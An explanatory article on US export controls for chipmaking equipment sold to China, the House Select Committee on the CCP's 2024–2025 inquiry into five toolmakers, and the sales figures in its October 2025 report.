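# Congressional investigations into chipmaking equipment sales to China, and the bills that followed

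## Chipmaking tools and the export rules in force before the inquiry

Chipmaking tools are the machines that build chips on silicon discs called wafers and inspect them during production. Official texts call them semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME. Five companies make most of them: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Since 2023, members of the US Congress have asked why Chinese chipmakers can buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of these machines a year while the US government tries to keep China from making advanced chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which Congress set up to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party, obtained sales data from all five companies and published its findings in October 2025. The committee's call for country-wide bans contributed to the MATCH Act, a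 bill introduced in April 2026. In early December 2026, Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense bill.

The United States had been restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China since 2020, and its allies had joined in 2023. The lawmakers complained about what those restrictions did not cover.

### What a fab buys

A fab, or chip factory, builds a chip in layers, repeating roughly the same steps for each. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer. A machine called a track coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. After the track develops the pattern, an etch tool cuts it into the film below and a cleaning tool removes the residue. Inspection and measurement tools check for defects and for misalignment between layers. Other machines implant atoms to adjust the silicon's electrical behavior, or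 heat the wafer for an instant to activate those atoms. Making one chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and a fab can cost tens of billions of dollars to build and equip.

The five toolmakers account for an estimated 80–85% of world sales. ASML makes lithography machines and holds about 83% of that market; its rivals Canon and Nikon mainly sell machines for making older kinds of chips. Lam Research concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning tools. Tokyo Electron sells all of those, as well as tracks. Applied Materials has products in most segments except lithography and tracks, and KLA specializes in inspection and measurement. A rule that binds only American companies can send orders to Tokyo Electron where their products overlap. No American company competes seriously with ASML in lithography.

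Lithography gets most of the attention because it limits how fine a pattern can be. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost hundreds of millions of dollars apiece, and the Dutch government has never allowed their export to China. The most advanced lithography that China can still buy is DUV immersion, which prints with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. A fab can use multipatterning to print a denser pattern than such a machine can manage in one pass, by splitting it into several coarser patterns and printing them in turn. Each extra pass requires more deposition, more etching and very precise alignment. ASML told the Select Committee that its best DUV machines could reach 3–5 nanometers only in combination with advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the share of working chips would probably be too low to be profitable. Etch and deposition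 tools therefore matter to export control almost as much as lithography machines do.

Fabs also depend on the toolmakers to maintain and service the machines long after the sale. Without that support, a production line soon stops being commercially competitive.

### Which chips count as advanced

The industry grades chips by "node", a figure in nanometers (nm) that roughly tracks their sophistication. A smaller node packs more transistors into a chip, which then does the same computing with less power and in less space. Logic chips do the calculating, DRAM is working memory, and NAND flash is storage. The Select Committee sorted all of them into categories that generally follow US policy:

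| Category | Logic | NAND flash | DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 16/14 nm and below | 128 layers or more | roughly 18 nm and below |
| Foundational | above 16/14 nm, up to 40 nm | none | none |
| Legacy | above 40 nm | fewer than 128 layers | above 18 nm |

The 16/14 nm line marks the change from flat transistors to upright ones. It is also the level that matters for AI processors, and China still has little capacity there. Most of the world's logic production still uses older processes because older logic chips keep selling. Memory fabs, by contrast, upgrade continually, so the memory thresholds cover most of the memory that China makes, even though they are based on technology from several years ago.

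The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, made the official case for controlling the tools in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It argued that China was using advanced chips to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. A ban on selling China the chips would achieve little if China could buy the machines and make its own. Two years later, BIS put more emphasis on AI in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It wrote that large models can process battlefield information quickly and may make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

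An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in layers, as well as advanced logic, and it runs below its potential if the memory can't keep up. The original DRAM threshold measured only how finely a fab could draw its cells, so a fab could raise density by stacking layers or rearranging cells without crossing it. In December 2024 BIS replaced it with thresholds for memory cell area (below 0.0019 square micrometers) and density (above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter). By October 2025 it had widened the controls again, to cells below 0.0026 square micrometers and densities above 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter.

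Older chips also have military uses. They can be tougher and cheaper than advanced ones, and the Select Committee listed weapon systems and surveillance equipment among the products that use them, along with cars and factory machinery. BIS nonetheless aimed its rules at advanced production, and said it had calibrated them to avoid significant harm to global commercial supply chains. Chinese buyers could still get most of what a fab needs only for older chips.

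### From the SMIC listing to the controls of October 2022

BIS first acted against China's leading chipmaker through the Entity List, a register of organizations that exporters may send US-controlled goods to only with a license. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on it. They can add an organization by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

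In December 2020 the US Commerce Department added the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) to its Entity List. SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker and its most advanced producer of logic chips. The notice in the Federal Register (2020) cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and China's military industry, and China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, under which the government works to remove barriers between civilian and defense industries.

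The listing covered SMIC and ten affiliates, but only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below faced a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*. Under that policy, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it. BIS reviewed applications for all other items case by case. It wrote this standard for SMIC and its affiliates alone, as the law firm Orrick noted in *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021).

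The word "uniquely" limits which tools the test covers. An EUV machine meets the test, but an etcher that a fab can use for both 28 nm and 7 nm chips arguably doesn't, since the 7 nm line is not the only one that needs it. Tools needed for both advanced and older chips are called node-agnostic, and an export official can't tell from the type of tool which chips it will be used to make. BIS later licensed many sales to SMIC under this policy.

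A listing also reaches only the names on it. In October 2022 BIS added controls that covered the whole of China, in three parts.

The rule added certain advanced chipmaking tools, under the new control number 3B090, to the Commerce Control List, the catalog of goods that need a license for particular destinations. Exporters now needed a license to ship these tools to anyone in China.

It also created an end-use control, a rule that depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. Exporters need a license for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if they know it is going to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, but decides case by case when the fab belongs to a company headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. The control applies whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List. CXMT, China's leading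 DRAM maker, was not on that list when the Select Committee reported in October 2025, but the control covered its advanced production.

The remaining part required "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a license before supporting advanced chipmaking in China, even where US export rules didn't cover the goods themselves. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022) lists the forms of support: shipping such goods, facilitating their shipment, and servicing them. Earlier rules of this kind generally applied only when the person knew that the work contributed to a forbidden end use, such as a missile program. BIS argued that military-civil fusion had made this too hard to establish, so it required a license even when the person couldn't tell what the chips were for.

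In practice, the rule meant that American engineers now needed permission from the U.S. government to repair a Japanese etcher in an advanced Chinese fab. It did not restrict Japanese engineers from doing the same work.

In October 2023 BIS added more tools, split the 3B090 list between two control numbers, 3B001 and 3B002, and extended the license requirement to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo.

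### The Netherlands and Japan in 2023

The 2022 U.S. tool controls did not cover most Dutch and Japanese machines, so the U.S. government turned to diplomacy. In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments issued their own country-wide controls on advanced tools. The House Select Committee on the CCP described these controls as similar to the American ones.

China could not buy EUV machines, but it had been buying ASML's three best DUV immersion models, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted their export to China. The next models down, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, are useful for making 28 nm chips and can also produce 7 nm chips, though probably with much lower efficiency. The US government required a license for these two models only when the buyer was one of a select set of advanced fabs. Other Chinese chipmakers continued to order the NXT:1980i,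 which they could do without a US license.

The allies' controls on buyers were weaker than their controls on machines. Both allies restricted sales of some specified tools to particular end users, but the committee found that neither matched the American limits on selling any tool or service to listed Chinese companies.

### December 2024 and the exemption for 33 countries

The next big package took effect on December 2, 2024, shortly after the Select Committee began investigating the toolmakers. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counted new controls on 24 types of chipmaking tools and three types of software. BIS also wrote two new foreign direct product rules (FDPRs), which extend US export controls to goods made abroad because American technology went into them.

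One of the new rules covers advanced tools bound for anywhere in China. The other covers a wider range of tools bound for companies marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List. Nine newly listed companies and seven already on the list received that mark.

A foreign-made tool on the relevant list can fall under either rule by any of these routes:

- it is the direct product of specified US technology or software;
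- it comes from a plant whose main equipment is a direct product of such technology;
- it contains something, such as a chip, that came from a plant of that kind.

The last route covers the most tools. BIS had concluded from supply-chain data that American tools were so common in the world's fabs that one could presume any chip had passed through at least one of them. It therefore told exporters to treat even a single chip inside a tool as a warning sign that the tool falls under US control. Since virtually every complex chipmaking tool contains a chip, by this reasoning BIS could claim authority over almost any such tool in the world, including ASML's and Tokyo Electron's.

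It then declined to use most of that authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries excluded from these license requirements, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and most of the rest of Europe, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Malaysia or Singapore. BIS said it excluded the listed countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the legal power to control the key tools themselves.

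The exemption depends on both who makes a tool and where it is shipped from. A Dutch or Japanese company does not need an American license to ship an advanced tool to China from its home country, but it may need one to ship from a factory in Malaysia.

### One etch tool, two fabs

By the end of 2024, two kinds of export control were in force. A country-wide control limits sales of a type of tool to every buyer in a country, with stated exceptions. An entity-based control limits sales to named buyers, or to fabs that do specified work. Which kind works better became the main dispute over the Select Committee's recommendations.

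The control numbers follow the same division. Numbers 3B001 and 3B002 cover the country-wide list, more than three dozen tools that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regards as useful only for advanced chips. Numbers 3B993 and 3B994, which BIS created in December 2024, cover the fab-specific list. These tools help make advanced chips, but BIS judges that they also have legitimate uses in older production and so "do not warrant nationwide license requirements".

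The December 2024 package mostly tightened the rules, but it also moved seven types of tool from the country-wide list to the fab-specific one. These included two kinds of deposition equipment, cleaning and annealing tools, the less advanced DUV machines, and a type of etcher that cuts deep, narrow features with vertical walls.

Suppose an American company has two identical etchers of that last type to sell. One customer is a Chinese fab that makes 7 nm logic chips. The end-use control applies, so the seller needs a license, and BIS presumes denial. If the fab's owner is on the Entity List, the seller needs a license for that reason too. The other customer is a Chinese fab that makes 28 nm chips for cars and is not on any list. The seller can ship that machine without a license.

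What happens to a machine after installation is harder to control. If the second fab hands its etcher to the first, US rules treat the handover as a transfer to a new end user, which requires a license just as an export would. The second fab might also keep the machine and quietly start making more advanced chips with it, which changes the end use. The seller's duty depends on what it knows or has reason to know, and either change is hard to notice once the machine is in a Chinese factory.

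BIS had partly anticipated this. The December 2024 rule added eight warning signs that exporters must resolve before going ahead with a deal. One is a new customer that shares senior managers or lead engineers with a company on the Entity List. Another is a new customer's request for a tool that the seller designed for a buyer now on the list, since the new customer may have taken over that buyer's work. A third is a request to service a machine that someone has altered for more advanced production. A physical connection between the 28 nm fab and one that makes advanced chips is also a warning sign, and the seller must treat the two as a single facility unless it can show that the older line is separate.

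If Tokyo Electron sells a comparable etcher and ships it from Japan, the American FDPR does not apply, because Japan is on the list of 33. The US-persons rule does not apply either, provided no American takes part. Whether the 7 nm fab may have the machine depends only on Japanese law.

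## How lawmakers came to question the toolmakers, 2023 to early 2025

In late August 2023 the Chinese electronics company Huawei began selling a 5G smartphone, the Mate 60 Pro, that ran on a 7 nm chip from SMIC. BIS had written its October 2022 controls to keep Chinese fabs from making chips that advanced, and both companies were already on the Entity List. Members of Congress spent more than a year pressing the Biden administration about how SMIC had made the chip, and began questioning the toolmakers only in November 2024.

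### SMIC's 7 nm chip and the letters of 2023

About a week after the phone went on sale, Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the Select Committee, called on the Commerce Department to end all technology exports to Huawei and SMIC, according to Fox Business' *Chair of bipartisan panel on China calls for blocking tech exports*.

On September 14 he and nine other House Republicans wrote to Alan Estevez, the head of BIS. The signatories included the chairs of the Armed Services, Energy and Commerce, and Foreign Affairs committees. They argued that American technology is so common in chipmaking that SMIC had probably broken US export rules to produce the chip (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They wanted full blocking sanctions on Huawei and SMIC, a ban on importing SMIC's chips, criminal charges against executives, and Entity List entries that covered every subsidiary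 and applied to foreign-made goods. They also told BIS to refuse both companies any new licenses and revoke the ones it had already granted.

The demand to deny all new SMIC licenses mattered most for chipmaking tools, because the "uniquely required" test of 2020 still gave toolmakers a fair chance of a license to sell SMIC machines that could make both advanced and older chips.

Senator Marco Rubio (2023) wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo the same day. He argued that the phone showed that the administration's "small yard, high fence" approach of strictly guarding a short list of technologies had failed. He called for tougher restrictions and the withdrawal of Huawei's export licenses.

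Three weeks later Gallagher and Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, bypassed the Commerce Department and wrote to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Their letter, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Gallagher Urge White House to Rectify Commerce's Export Control Failures* (2023), blamed officials at BIS rather than export controls themselves. BIS, they wrote, had been helping SMIC for more than a decade. In 2007 it had made SMIC a "validated end-user", a status that lets a foreign company receive certain goods without individual licenses. In 2015 it had lifted controls on some production tools, including lithography machines, and it had then written the permissive licensing policy of 2020.

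Gallagher and McCaul asked Sullivan to have the 2022 rules updated to limit workarounds for both chips and tools. They also asked what had changed Raimondo's mind. In September she had told Congress there was "no evidence" that SMIC could make such chips at scale, but by October she was calling the two companies' capabilities "deeply disturbing". BIS added more tools to its controls later that month but did not change the SMIC licensing policy.

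### Two Democrats ask for a pause

Congress was divided over tighter controls. In August 2024, while BIS was considering another round of tool controls, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and Alex Padilla, a Democratic senator, asked Estevez to hold off (Lofgren and Padilla 2024). Both represent California, where Lam Research and KLA have their headquarters.

They supported targeted controls and said that neither they nor the companies they had spoken to wanted to re-enter the Chinese market. But they complained that the United States had acted without its allies. They wrote that no other country had anything like the Entity List, that the allies' licensing was much more lenient, and that only the United States restricted tools for memory chips.

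Lofgren and Padilla's best example was Lam, which by their account had a world monopoly on certain machines for etching memory chips before 2022. Late that year, Lam had to leave its machines behind at YMTC, China's largest maker of NAND flash. Tokyo Electron was working in the same fab and developed a similar technology "in an extremely short timeframe" to take Lam's place. KLA told the two lawmakers that it had lost a market for EUV inspection technology to the same rival, even inside the United States. They also cited research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls had damaged the affected American firms and that China had bought more from foreign firms with similar products.

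They asked BIS to pause further unilateral controls until it could show that these would not damage American competitiveness, and warned that another round could put longstanding companies into a "death spiral". Some of this evidence came from companies with an obvious interest in the outcome, but the Select Committee's leaders also thought that foreign toolmakers were supplying what American ones could not. They drew the opposite conclusion, that Washington should make its allies stop those sales.

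### October 2024: the allies and the Huawei network

By then John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, had succeeded Gallagher as chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP. He worked closely with Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's ranking Democrat, and in October 2024 the two wrote privately to the Dutch and Japanese governments. The committee later disclosed that they had praised both countries as partners and acknowledged the "perceived cost" of export controls, but warned that joint controls would lose their effect if every update took a year or more.

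The October 15 letter to Japan's ambassador, Shigeo Yamada, soon became public. Wu (2024), in *US Lawmakers Urge Japan to Curb Export of Chip-Making Equipment to China*, reported that it included a threat of US action if Japan did not act. Washington could extend the foreign direct product rule to require a US license for shipping China any sophisticated machine made with American technology, whether in Japan or elsewhere. It could also deny US chip subsidies to companies that sold advanced tools to China.

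Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi dismissed the argument that controls had hurt the toolmakers, pointing to the sharp rise in the companies' share prices. This is a weak answer to Lofgren and Padilla, because a company's shares can rise with world demand for chips even while a foreign competitor takes its Chinese customers.

The next day they wrote to Raimondo about Huawei. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Urging Action Against Huawei's Clandestine Chip Network* (2024) alleged that the company was secretly building up its own network of fabs and filling them with American tools. It named three firms, Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn. None was on the Entity List, so toolmakers could generally sell them node-agnostic machines without a license.

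The case began with a fourth firm, Pengxinwei (PXW), which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2022 because of the risk that it would pass goods to another listed company. An investment group owned by the city of Shenzhen controlled PXW, and the lawmakers wrote that the same group was understood to control SwaySure and believed to control Pengxinxu. Former Huawei executives ran SwaySure, which was reportedly developing memory chips for AI and collaborating with Huawei on research. Chinese media had described PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu as pillars of Shenzhen's plan to expand chipmaking.

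The lawmakers said much less about SiEn, a Qingdao company. They referred to press reports, some based on site visits, about all these firms, but gave no details of SiEn's ownership or management. A year later, the committee added that Huawei had at least seriously discussed investing in SiEn.

None of this showed that any machine had moved from one fab to another, but the lawmakers argued that a risk of diversion had been enough to list PXW and should be enough to list its sister companies. They added that long negotiations with the allies were giving Huawei time to stockpile tools. BIS put all three firms on the Entity List that December.

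McCaul was still pressing BIS to inspect all of SMIC's fabs, including SMIC South, the subsidiary that had made the phone chip. In an early November letter, he asked the bureau to pause every existing SMIC license if China did not immediately agree to a full audit (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The Commerce Department said it had received the letter and would respond. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*, McCaul wrote of a "growing bipartisan frustration" with BIS and complained that it knew about the companies around PXW and refused to act.

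### The questions to the five toolmakers

On November 7, 2024, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to the chief executives of the five toolmakers. The Select Committee had complained that the Commerce Department was not getting enough data from the industry, according to IO+'s *European interests in chip industry further pressured by U.S. Congress's demands* (2024), a Dutch technology news site. Now it would ask the industry directly. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024) lists the same questions for all five companies, with answers due by December 1:

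- revenue from China in fiscal years 2022, 2023 and 2024 to date, including how much came from sales under a US license, from companies on US restriction lists and their affiliates, from buyers in which the Chinese state held at least 50.1%, and from distributors outside China;
- every application for a US export license since January 2021, with its outcome and the name of the end user;
- the number of machines of each model shipped to China each year since January 2021, and the most advanced node each model could handle;
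- the company's 30 largest customers in China;
- the number of its export-compliance staff there;
- where in the world it manufactured and shipped from;
- any plans to move more production offshore.

The lawmakers worded two of these requests carefully. For customers on a restriction list, they asked which sales the company had made after the listing. The answers would separate sales that continued despite a listing from sales to firms that the government had not yet identified. They also defined a machine's most advanced node as the most advanced one that any customer had qualified it for. If one customer used an etcher at 7 nm, the toolmaker couldn't describe the same model as a 28 nm tool just because its Chinese buyer made 28 nm chips.

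The questions about factories and offshoring bore on which country's export rules applied.

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) justified the inquiry in its letter to KLA by saying that China was buying more chipmaking tools than the United States, South Korea and Taiwan combined. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi took this comparison from a Nikkei Asia article published that September, and gave neither the amounts spent nor the period covered. The comparison covers tools for every kind of chip, so it is better evidence of how fast China was building fabs than of its progress toward advanced chipmaking. The lawmakers considered both a threat, writing that China could supply chips to Russia's war effort, make advances in AI, and feel freer to threaten Taiwan if it no longer feared American sanctions.

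Reuters reported in *US lawmakers press top chip equipment makers for details on China sales* (2024) that the letters arrived amid opposition, some of it from Democrats, to the controls that BIS would issue in December. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi addressed that opposition in the letters, writing that stricter controls were compatible with a thriving tool industry. None of the five companies immediately responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

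### What the committee could compel

The House of Representatives created the Select Committee on January 10, 2023, through *H. Res. 11* (2023). The Speaker could appoint up to 16 members, seven of them in consultation with the minority leader, according to Congress Docket's summary in *H.Res. 11* (2023). When a new Congress convened in January 2025, the House renewed the committee and explicitly extended its mandate to threats against American allies and partners. By the summer of 2026, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had replaced Krishnamoorthi as ranking member and was signing the committee's letters.

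The committee can request information, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and publish its findings. It cannot legislate, as Mondaq's *US House of Representatives Forms Select Committee on US-China Economic Competition* explains, but it can recommend laws to the rest of Congress. It also cannot change export rules or prosecute anyone, because those powers belong to BIS and the Justice Department.

The November letters were requests, not subpoenas. They were still awkward for ASML because toolmakers treat their customer relationships as confidential. IO+ judged that the company could hardly refuse, since its American branch employed 8,000 people.

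Laurens Dassen, who leads the Volt party in the Dutch parliament, asked his government to stand up to Washington and to consider using the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law for countering economic pressure from other countries. The trade minister declined in a written reply, saying that American lawmakers were free to question private companies and that ASML would decide for itself how to answer (Dassen and Klever, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*). She pointed out that the committee had sent ASML written questions and had not asked it to appear.

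### Lam's missed deadlines

The committee had its most public trouble with Lam, an American company. Lam missed the December 1 deadline, then told the committee that it could produce nothing before December 19. The committee accepted that date on condition that the answer was complete. On February 10, 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lam's chief executive, Timothy Archer, that the company had missed the second deadline as well. The committee set a third deadline of February 21 and warned that it might resort to "compulsory process", which in practice means a subpoena.

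That letter lists nearly everything requested in November as outstanding, including license applications, shipments by model and the 30 largest customers. It omits total revenue from China and the location of Lam's factories, so Lam may have answered those questions. The House Select Committee on the CCP made the matter public the same day in *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025), in which Krishnamoorthi said that the only thing more dangerous than China getting advanced chips might be China getting the machines to make them.

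Lam handed over its data, and in October 2025 the committee wrote that all five companies had cooperated. The committee had shown each company summaries of the relevant findings at several stages and had incorporated some of their comments. It was not looking for illegal conduct and alleged none. Each company told the committee that it complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so.

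The committee assumed that the companies' figures were accurate and did not audit them. The companies counted sales to restricted customers in different ways. Applied Materials used the lists of restricted customers as they stood in November 2024 and left out the listed companies' affiliates. The other four used the February 2025 lists and included affiliates, so the committee had to leave Applied out of some of its main comparisons.

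## What the October 2025 report found

The House Select Committee on the CCP published *Selling the Forges of the Future* on October 7, 2025, eleven months after the letters to the toolmakers. The committee drew on the five companies' sales figures for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and the first months of fiscal 2025, Chinese corporate records, and published sources. It concluded that the Chinese chip companies that most worried the US government were among the toolmakers' biggest customers, and that the existing rules mostly allowed these sales. It did not allege any illegality.

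The committee did not publish the data behind the report. Most of the footnotes on company figures cite only documents on file, so outsiders can check the numbers only against each other and against the companies' disclosures to investors. Most of the numbers pass these checks, but a few are inconsistent with each other, and some support a milder conclusion than the committee's.

### $38 billion from China

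In fiscal 2024 the five companies took in $38 billion from China, 39% of their combined worldwide revenue of $97.5 billion. The $38 billion includes servicing as well as machines, and tools for older chips as well as advanced ones, so it covers more than the "sophisticated gear" described in ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. It also includes sales to chip facilities based in China, which may include foreign-owned fabs.

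Tokyo Electron depended on China the most, for 44% of its revenue, followed by Lam (42%), KLA (41%), and ASML and Applied Materials (36% each), according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release on the findings, *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025).

The committee wrote that sales to China had grown by 66% since 2022, to $38 billion, so sales in 2022 were about $22.9 billion. According to the press release, sales to Chinese state-owned companies were $9.5 billion that year, or 42% of the toolmakers' China revenue, which implies a total of about $22.6 billion. Rounding explains the difference between the two estimates.

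China's share of the five companies' revenue rose by 56%, from about 25% in 2022 to 39% in 2024, so their worldwide revenue in 2022 must have been around $90 billion. Their sales outside China fell by roughly $7 billion over the same period, from about $67 billion to $59.5 billion, while sales to China grew by $15 billion.

That decline supports the companies' explanation for the boom, which the committee put in a footnote. Some of the toolmakers said that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, and that they had made up the lost revenue by filling Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. ASML had given shareholders the same explanation in its report on 2023, which TechPowerUp quoted. It said that its Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered for two years, and that it could "backfill" those orders when other customers postponed deliveries. China's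 share of ASML's sales rose from 26.3% in 2023 to 36% in 2024, so the backlog alone explains the 2024 share only if ASML was still clearing it that year.

If the companies are right, the 66% overstates how fast Chinese demand was growing, because some of the 2022 demand was recorded as revenue in 2023 and 2024. The machines are still just as useful to the fabs that received them, and the explanation doesn't address the committee's main concern, which was who the buyers were.

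The committee's total for 2024 also combines companies' figures for different 12-month periods without adjusting them. Lam's fiscal 2024 ended in June 2024, Applied's in October and ASML's in December, while one company supplied calendar-year figures instead of fiscal-year ones. The total therefore includes purchases from a period of at least 18 months, and $38 billion only approximates what China spent in calendar 2024. This has little effect on the growth rates, because each company's figures run from one of its own years to the next.

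### State-owned buyers

All of the growth in the toolmakers' China sales came from Chinese state-owned companies. The committee kept the 50.1% ownership threshold from its letters and relied on the toolmakers to identify which customers met it. Sales to these companies rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, when they made up 69% of the toolmakers' China revenue. By subtraction, sales to all other customers in China fell from about $13 billion to about $12 billion. The share of worldwide revenue from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled at each of the five toolmakers.

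The committee inferred that anyone who sells to China's chip industry must deal with companies "under the direct command of the CCP". Ownership figures don't prove this, because a city investment fund may hold 51% of a fab and let its managers choose the equipment. But the figures do make it harder to treat the boom as ordinary commercial demand, because a state owner can keep paying for a fab that a private investor would abandon.

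The committee also took the totals as a measure of China's dependence, arguing that Chinese fabs would get such equipment elsewhere or build it at home if they could. Chinese toolmakers supplied 14% of their home market in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, and 3.2% of the world market. A 2015 government roadmap had called for Chinese-made DUV immersion machines by 2025, but no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable one. The state was still spending heavily to reduce its dependence, and its national chip investment fund had raised an estimated $100 billion in three rounds.

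Equipment makers can also depend on China, and a company that earns 40% of its revenue there has good reason to fear losing it. The committee responded to this concern by quoting the companies' executives. In November 2022 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were shut out, customers would build the fabs elsewhere, perhaps after a temporary hiccup, and that this "doesn't change the 2030 picture that much". A month earlier, KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, had told investors that it did not matter much to KLA if customers chose not to invest in China, because they would invest somewhere else. Both men were speaking when China supplied about a quarter of the five companies' revenue. They were also reassuring shareholders about the long run and did not address what a sudden ban would cost in its first few years.

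### The customers that all five shared

The committee called a company a restricted entity if it was on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or the Treasury's investment-ban list, or if it was a known affiliate of a company on one of them. The Entity List limits exports, while the Treasury's list stops Americans from making certain investments and the Pentagon's identifies companies with ties to the Chinese military or to military-civil fusion. A toolmaker could therefore sell to some restricted entities without a license.

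Eight companies were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of every toolmaker from 2022 to 2024. Five of the eight were restricted entities: SMIC's Beijing operation, the memory maker YMTC, and the three firms that the lawmakers had linked to Huawei in October 2024 (SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn). Four of the toolmakers also had other SMIC companies among their top customers.

SMIC was a restricted entity throughout that period and YMTC for most of it. BIS did not list the other three until December 2024, so almost all the sales to them in the committee's data came before they were on any list. The committee thought the toolmakers should have been more cautious anyway, because the government had long voiced concern about associates of these companies.

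CXMT's case suggests that the figures for restricted entities may be too low. CXMT, a DRAM maker, was on the Pentagon's list, and four of the five toolmakers sold to it. All five sold to Changxin Jidian, which has the same ultimate owner. The committee said the two companies support each other's work, but it classed Changxin Jidian as unrestricted, even though the committee's definition of a restricted entity included known affiliates.

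The committee relied mostly on U.S. government listings to show that these customers served the Chinese military. The Pentagon had named SMIC and YMTC as military companies. BIS had listed YMTC in 2022 because of the risk that it would pass American technology to Hikvision, whose cameras the Chinese government uses to watch Uyghurs and other minorities. The committee also cited nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, most of them for work by firms outside the traditional defense industry. It did not trace chips from any of the five fabs into a weapon, and its sales figures cover only the equipment the fabs bought, not what they made with it.

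The committee also had a commercial concern about these customers. The Shenzhen state investment group behind SwaySure, Pengxinxu and the earlier-listed PXW also owns SiCarrier, a toolmaker whose subsidiaries work on etching, lithography, optics and chipmaking chemicals. One subsidiary had reportedly built a prototype DUV machine, which SMIC was testing. Access to the foreign tools in its sister companies' fabs could help SiCarrier learn to copy them, and the committee expected the foreign toolmakers' customers to switch to SiCarrier once its machines were good enough.

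The report was less careful about SiCarrier's finances. It stated that the company had recently raised $2.8 billion, but cited a May 2025 Reuters story whose headline said only that SiCarrier was seeking the money. It then contrasted this with the $700 million that Applied Materials had raised since 2022. Applied funds its expansion mainly from profits, as the committee acknowledged, so outside fundraising is a poor measure of its resources.

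### Two ways of counting sales to restricted entities

The lists of restricted entities kept growing during the period under study, so the committee measured sales to those entities in two ways. The time-of-sale measure counts a sale only if the buyer was already restricted when it bought. The February 2025 measure counts every sale since 2022 to a buyer that was restricted by February 2025, even if the government had listed the buyer only weeks before.

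If a toolmaker sold machines to SMIC and SwaySure in March 2024, both measures would include the sale to SMIC, but only the February 2025 measure would include the sale to SwaySure, because BIS listed SwaySure nine months after the deal. The time-of-sale measure is better for judging whether companies respected a restriction, while the February 2025 measure is better for seeing how much equipment ended up with companies that the government came to regard as dangerous.

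By the February 2025 measure, restricted entities accounted for 45% of the combined China revenue of ASML, Tokyo Electron, Lam and KLA from 2022 to 2024. The committee left out Applied Materials because the company counted differently. The four companies' sales to these entities more than doubled over the period, both in dollars and as a share of worldwide revenue.

The two measures give very different pictures of the American companies:

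| Share of worldwide revenue, fiscal 2024 | Buyer restricted at time of sale | Buyer restricted by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lam and KLA | 2% | 20% |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 9% | 19% |

The American companies, Lam and KLA, depended on these buyers about as much as the foreign companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron, did. But the American companies made nearly all of their sales before the government listed the buyer, while the foreign companies made about half of theirs afterward. In the committee's view, a listing did hold American companies back, but it came too late and left foreign companies free to keep selling.

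The three American companies together sold $786 million to already restricted entities in fiscal 2024, while Tokyo Electron sold these entities $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The American total had fallen by 56% since 2022, so it was about $1.8 billion that year. The foreign total had more than tripled, so it was below $1.4 billion in 2022. The American companies therefore sold more to these entities than their foreign rivals did in 2022, but less than a fifth as much two years later.

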